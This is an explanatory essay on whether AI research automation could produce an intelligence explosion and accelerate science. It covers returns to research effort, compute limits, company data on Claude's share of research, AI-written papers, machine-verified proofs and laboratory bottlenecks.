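In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the broader forecast that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. They reason that the research effort of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of people, so total effort will surge once AI systems contribute about as much as people do. The speedup does not require r to exceed 1, as long as investment in hardware keeps adding researchers. In the research-productivity equation, the steady growth rate of A is proportional to the growth rate of S, whatever the values of λ and β. American research effort has doubled about every 16 years since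 the 1930s, so progress ten times as fast would need it to double every 1.6 years, or to grow 76-fold in a decade. It is easy to imagine copies of a program multiplying that fast, but much less clear that they could replace the laboratories and field trials that are part of today's research effort.

### Computing power, training time and falling returns

AI research requires computing power for experiments as well as ideas about what to try. Computing power grew rapidly throughout the period used to estimate r, and if it caused much of the progress, estimates of r that credit researchers with all of it are too high. Suppose S is L^a × K^(1−a), where L is the number of researchers, K is the number of experiments they can run, and a is the weight of labor. If L grows in proportion to A while K stays fixed, growth accelerates only when a × r exceeds 1. With equal weights, r would have to be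 above 2. If extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments, growth does not accelerate even when r is very high.

However, K can grow even if the hardware stays fixed, because better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If the number of experiments grows in proportion to A, the threshold returns to 1. Forethought adds that automated researchers could design experiments more carefully, stop them sooner and work more on prompting, which needs little computing power. They could also test ideas on small models. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

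Small experiments predict an algorithm's benefit less reliably when that benefit depends on scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes a hypothetical design that saves only 10 percent in small training runs but makes large ones four times as efficient. If a company discovers such a design, then builds much larger models and credits the whole fourfold gain to the algorithm, its estimate of r will be too high for a world with fixed hardware.

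Davidson thinks the error is small, because companies probably compare new algorithms with old ones every few months. Once an algorithm is part of the baseline, later gains from using it at a larger scale no longer count as new progress. But even a modest error could matter when r is near 1. In another of his invented examples, a company triples its computing power in a year and measures an efficiency gain of about 3.3-fold, but the gain is only 2.5-fold when measured at the original scale. Using the smaller figure lowers the growth rate by about a quarter, enough to turn an r of 1.2 into 0.9. His argument also applies less well to the image-recognition estimate, which draws on systems built up to a decade apart.

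Training time could impose a different limit. The largest models take months to train. If every generation needs a run of the same length and can improve on the last by only a certain factor, progress is exponential at best. Developers could shorten the runs by giving up some of the improvement. After a 30-fold gain in training efficiency, for example, they could train in a third of the time and still make the system effectively ten times larger. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an explosion without preventing it, but allows that progress might depend on runs that can't keep getting shorter.

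Returns would also fall as the easiest improvements ran out. There is a limit to how good a program a fixed set of computers can run, and r must drop to zero at that limit. An explosion would therefore eventually level off like Price's logistic curve, however steeply it began. Forethought sees no reason why the limit should lie just above human ability, and nothing suggests that people are the most intelligent beings possible. But Forethought doesn't estimate how soon r would fall below 1. Progress could stop accelerating long before the limit, particularly if researchers have been picking the easy improvements at each new scale of hardware, because with fixed hardware they would have no new scale to move to.

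### Evidence from AI companies

Anthropic has begun to publish how much of its research its Claude models do. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, covers the share of research done by AI, the oversight of AI agents and the use of computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90 percent, but did none of it entirely on its own. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic produced these figures by drawing about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and having Claude rate how far each kind of work was automated.

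This measures automation, which could rise rapidly while research speeds up only modestly. If the 26 percent had taken 26 percent of researchers' time and now took none, and nothing else changed, research would be 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with the remaining work, or smaller, if people spend much of the time saved on supervision.

Estimates of the speedup differ widely. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that a line of code was worth as much as before, he calculated that researchers must have become more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree. Lines of code have the same weakness as papers as a measure of progress, since lines that are easier to write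 may also be less valuable. According to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, as described in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), AI has made the company's research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

Estimates also differ on how much a gain in researchers' productivity speeds up AI progress as a whole. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling the rate of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one observed, or roughly 40-fold. Redwood guesses that a fivefold gain would be enough. If progress rises as a power of labor productivity, the exponent is 0.19 on Anthropic's estimate and 0.43 on Redwood's. Both are well below 1, so even on Redwood's more optimistic guess, progress still depends heavily on computing power.

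Anson Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated from measurements of the models themselves that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, doubling every 4.6 months. A single average rate can't show whether growth is speeding up, and calculating r also requires the growth rate of research inputs. Sixfold gains imply an r of 2.6 if the input that mattered was a workforce doubling every year, but only 1.3 if it was computing power growing fourfold a year.

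Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), likewise credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that the largest models may still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models. The figure weakens the view that progress depends on ever larger training runs. It is less informative about the computing power used for experiments, and Kaplan still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

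Kaplan also published the trend in Anthropic's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training. The loss has fallen at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn the skills automated research needs most, writing code and solving scientific problems. A fall in loss also can't be converted directly into doublings of research ability, so it does not test whether r exceeds 1.

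Benchmark scores show changes of pace more directly. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments that was still growing in late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) examined the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company's scores rose in roughly a straight line before and after its speedup. Some people attribute Anthropic's speedup to AI agents helping with research, but nostalgebraist suspects that it was the same gain from reasoning that OpenAI had made earlier, when agents were still too weak to have caused it.

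That pattern looks more like a one-time shift to faster, steady growth than continuing acceleration. But the record after Anthropic's break is short, and equal steps on the index may not represent equal gains in the ability to do research. The acceleration model assumes that S grows in proportion to A, which was not yet the case in August 2026 because people still led most of Anthropic's research. Slow feedback at this stage is compatible with r above or below 1.

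The companies keep the most useful data private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Even with the unredacted evidence, researchers at both organizations were significantly uncertain how to interpret it.

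## Whether AI brings more discoveries or mainly more papers

In 1951 Price defended the number of papers as an index of scientific activity, provided that the mix of good and bad papers stayed the same. AI could undermine that condition by making papers easier to write. If scientists do the same research but split it into more manuscripts, or finish manuscripts they would once have abandoned, the number of papers rises without any increase in scientific activity.

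The mix of papers can also improve without the count showing it. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by its models on 372 open problems. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. They rate at least three of the results at the level of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Scopus, the database behind the newest count of the literature, recorded over four million articles in 2025, or about 722 every hour and a half, so the release would not be visible on Price's graph even though it made that day one of the most productive in the history of mathematics.

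### Manuscripts written with language models

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints, papers posted online before peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024. They had an OpenAI model rewrite abstracts from before 2023, then used the differences in wording to identify later abstracts probably written with a language model's help. They dated each author's adoption from the first such abstract and compared adopters' output with that of similar non-adopters before and after that date. Adoption was associated with a rise in output of 36 percent on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 53 percent on bioRxiv (biology) and 60 percent on SSRN (mainly social science and law).

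These are correlations. The method can detect adoption only when an author posts a paper, so authors who start a productive period for some other reason may seem to adopt AI just as it begins. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but it does not easily explain why the increase in output was 43 to 89 percent for scholars with Asian names at Asian institutions and 24 to 46 percent for scholars with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. That difference is consistent with language models saving time for people writing in a second language.

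Kusumegi and colleagues measured the quality of preprints by whether they had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex prose went with a higher chance of publication among papers written without a language model, but with a lower chance among papers written with one. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. Elaborate prose is therefore no longer a sign of careful work. However, these comparisons are within each group, so they don't show that papers written with a model are worse on average.

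Language models probably still had only a small effect on the size of the whole literature in 2024. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) estimated that the models had modified up to 22 percent of computer-science papers by September 2024, and up to 9 percent of papers in mathematics and the Nature journals. If all of that 22 percent came from authors who had raised their output by 36 percent, the models added about 6 percent to the field's total, which is little more than a year of normal growth.

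### AI methods and the range of topics

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined AI mostly as a research method. They identified 310,957 papers that used AI, or 0.75 percent of the 41.3 million they examined from six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations.

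Part of that gap could arise even if AI helped nobody. If a scientist counts as an AI user after publishing one AI paper, prolific scientists have more chances to qualify. If AI papers were scattered at random among authors, a scientist with 30 papers would have a 20 percent chance of having written at least one, compared with 2 percent for a scientist with three papers. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage persists among scientists with similar early careers. That comparison accounts for early differences, but scientists who publish more later on still have more chances to qualify. Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully establish the cause.

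They also found that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics. They placed each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects are close together, then measured how widely random batches of papers spread. Batches of AI papers spread 4.6 percent less than batches of other papers, apparently because AI research concentrates on topics with plentiful data. Papers citing the same AI paper cited one another 22 percent less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper, which suggests that many groups were working separately on the same popular problems.

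The 4.6 percent is a difference between two kinds of paper, though Hao and colleagues describe it as a shrinking of the range of topics that scientists study. Extra papers on popular topics can't narrow science as a whole unless they replace papers on other topics, and papers that make up 0.75 percent of the literature can't have replaced many. Kusumegi and colleagues found that people who write with language models cited somewhat more broadly, with more books and slightly newer, less famous work. Both findings could be right, since a scientist can read more widely and still choose a popular topic.

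### How more papers could slow a field

Johan Chu and James Evans argued in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021) that a large number of new papers can itself hold a field back. They studied 90 million papers in 241 subjects and found that the more papers a field publishes each year, the more its citations go to papers that are already highly cited. The top 1 percent of electrical engineering papers received 8.6 percent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 percent when it published 100,000. Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers fall back on well-known work, and that new ideas arrive too fast for any to gain a following.

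Fields grew during the same decades in which search engines changed how scientists find papers, so size may not be the only reason a field's list of famous papers stays the same. Citations measure attention, and a stable list could mean that readers overlook new ideas or that the field settled its basic questions early. If the cause is that scientists have too many papers to read, AI could make the problem worse by adding more, but it could also help by finding good papers that nobody has noticed.

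The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extended the argument to AI in *Could AI slow science?* (2025). They observe that the number of papers has grown rapidly while progress has grown much more slowly, and they compare producing papers faster to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at the toll booth. They also think AI can do direct harm, because scientists who use machine learning without understanding it make errors that reviewers miss, and because a model that predicts well can keep a wrong theory in use longer. Astronomers, for instance, could improve the predictions of an Earth-centered theory by adding more circles to the planets' orbits.

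For AI to reduce the total number of discoveries, and not just the number per paper, the additional papers must use up something that discoveries need, such as reviewers' time. That is plausible, because reviewers who can no longer judge a manuscript by its prose have to read it more closely. It is much less clear that the reviewing time lost would exceed the research time AI saves. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote before AI had solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics, and those solutions are hard to dismiss as just more papers.

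### Results that do not depend on counting papers

The economics writer Noah Smith took the optimistic view in an October 2026 essay, *A golden age of science is coming*. Mathematics gives this view the strongest support, because mathematicians had listed their important problems long before AI could attempt them. If AI solves a problem that has been famous for a century, nobody has to decide afterward whether it was important, as they do with Rescher's first-rate results.

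In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. The conjecture is roughly that a wave can focus very sharply only for a short time. The key to the proof was a new auxiliary differential equation, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026). The result also settles two other central conjectures in every dimension, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture. Mathematicians did not prove the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions until 2025. OpenAI had the proof on October 18 and, a day later, a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

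On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he made with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed it the next day, as *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several separate programs checked the logic.

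AI might still be solving only the famous problems that happen to suit it. OpenAI's models attempted about 4,000 problems to get their 372 results and, by the company's count, fully solved 63 percent of the 372, or about 6 percent of all those they tried. The Riemann hypothesis is better evidence that AI isn't limited to problems that suit it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, who points out that people had named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. However, the result wasn't fully automated. Alpöge provided months of expert guidance, whereas most of OpenAI's October 6 results came from a single prompt, according to a summary of press coverage in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

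Counts of solved problems can mislead too. One of the October papers proved that the zeta function has no zeros in a quarter of the strip where they might have been. Nobody had previously excluded a strip of any fixed width. Six weeks later, the proof of the full hypothesis implied the same result, but a count would include both.

Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true, and a machine-checked proof may not help them much. Written versions of Alpöge's proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he released no paper that a person could read. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's later October manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organize groups to understand them. Yet AI systems can build on results before people have understood them. Four other papers in the October 6 release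 cite the zeta-function result, and a paper on Hilbert's tenth problem, about whether equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two more of the new results. Price's idea that results lead to further results may therefore also hold for AI systems.

Progress in weather forecasting can also be measured without counting papers. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026), three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's hurricane model are, on average, as good as two-day forecasts from earlier models.

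Mathematics and hurricane forecasting both have easy, reliable checks. A computer can verify a proof, and forecasters can compare a prediction with the actual storm within days. Developers can use such checks to train a system by trial and error, and users can easily discard its failures, so even a large number of bad attempts does no harm. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything "you can definitely test." Many sciences lack a test that is both quick and easy. In Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Mihai Codreanu, an economist at Google, contrasts checking a proof, which takes only formal rules, with checking a predicted protein function, which requires someone to make the protein and test it in a living system.

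### Where the work now waits

The stages of research that AI does not speed up limit the speed of the whole. Suppose AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast and the rest takes as long as before. Research as a whole then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

A ten-month project might consist of seven months of analysis and writing followed by three months in the laboratory. If AI makes the analysis and writing ten times as fast, they take 0.7 months and the whole project takes 3.7 months, which is 2.7 times as fast. Even if they took no time, the three months in the laboratory would remain, so the project could not become more than about 3.3 times as fast.

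| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speedup of the whole if that share is twice as fast | If ten times as fast | If instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 70% | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 100 |

Scientists' own estimates imply modest gains so far. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google and academic partners, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, analyzed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. According to a Chinese news report, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), the 251 who were also surveyed estimated that AI made their research tasks almost twice as fast.

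The two estimates are consistent if AI helps with about a third of a scientist's work. Doing 14 hours of a 40-hour week twice as fast saves seven hours, which makes the whole week's work 1.2 times as fast. Both surveys probably attracted people who like AI, and people are poor judges of their own productivity, so even 1.2 may be too high.

Some of the saved time goes into checking AI output. Codreanu told Hall that in the Google survey, 89 percent of those who saved time spent more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46 percent spent more than a quarter. About 45 percent of OpenAI's respondents said that checking and correcting answers limited AI's value. Liao and colleagues found that scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request needed more scientific expertise.

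The larger delay comes later in the research process, when hypotheses have to be tested. A laboratory that can test ten hypotheses a year will still test only ten if AI proposes a hundred. In the Google survey, about 44 percent of scientists said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years toward later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41 percent reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

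The extra hypotheses are useful if AI also helps to choose among them. The formula assumes a fixed amount of laboratory work, but if better choices halved the number of experiments needed, the ten-month project would take 2.2 months, which is 4.5 times as fast. However, Codreanu and colleagues report a tendency toward safer questions, which could make more experiments succeed but make each success less valuable.

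Automating the experiments would remove more of the delay, but the Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that automated laboratories can be very expensive and mostly handle some kinds of chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Scientists also seem to use AI most where it already performs well, rather than on the problems they consider hardest. This is the main finding of Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), which covers 207,000 research sessions with Claude, according to the summary in Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026).

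Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) describes how thousands of AI agents analyzed existing data from millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes. The agents identified possible biological mechanisms, which scientists must now test by experiment. A paper that only listed these mechanisms would add as much to Price's count of papers as one that confirmed a mechanism.
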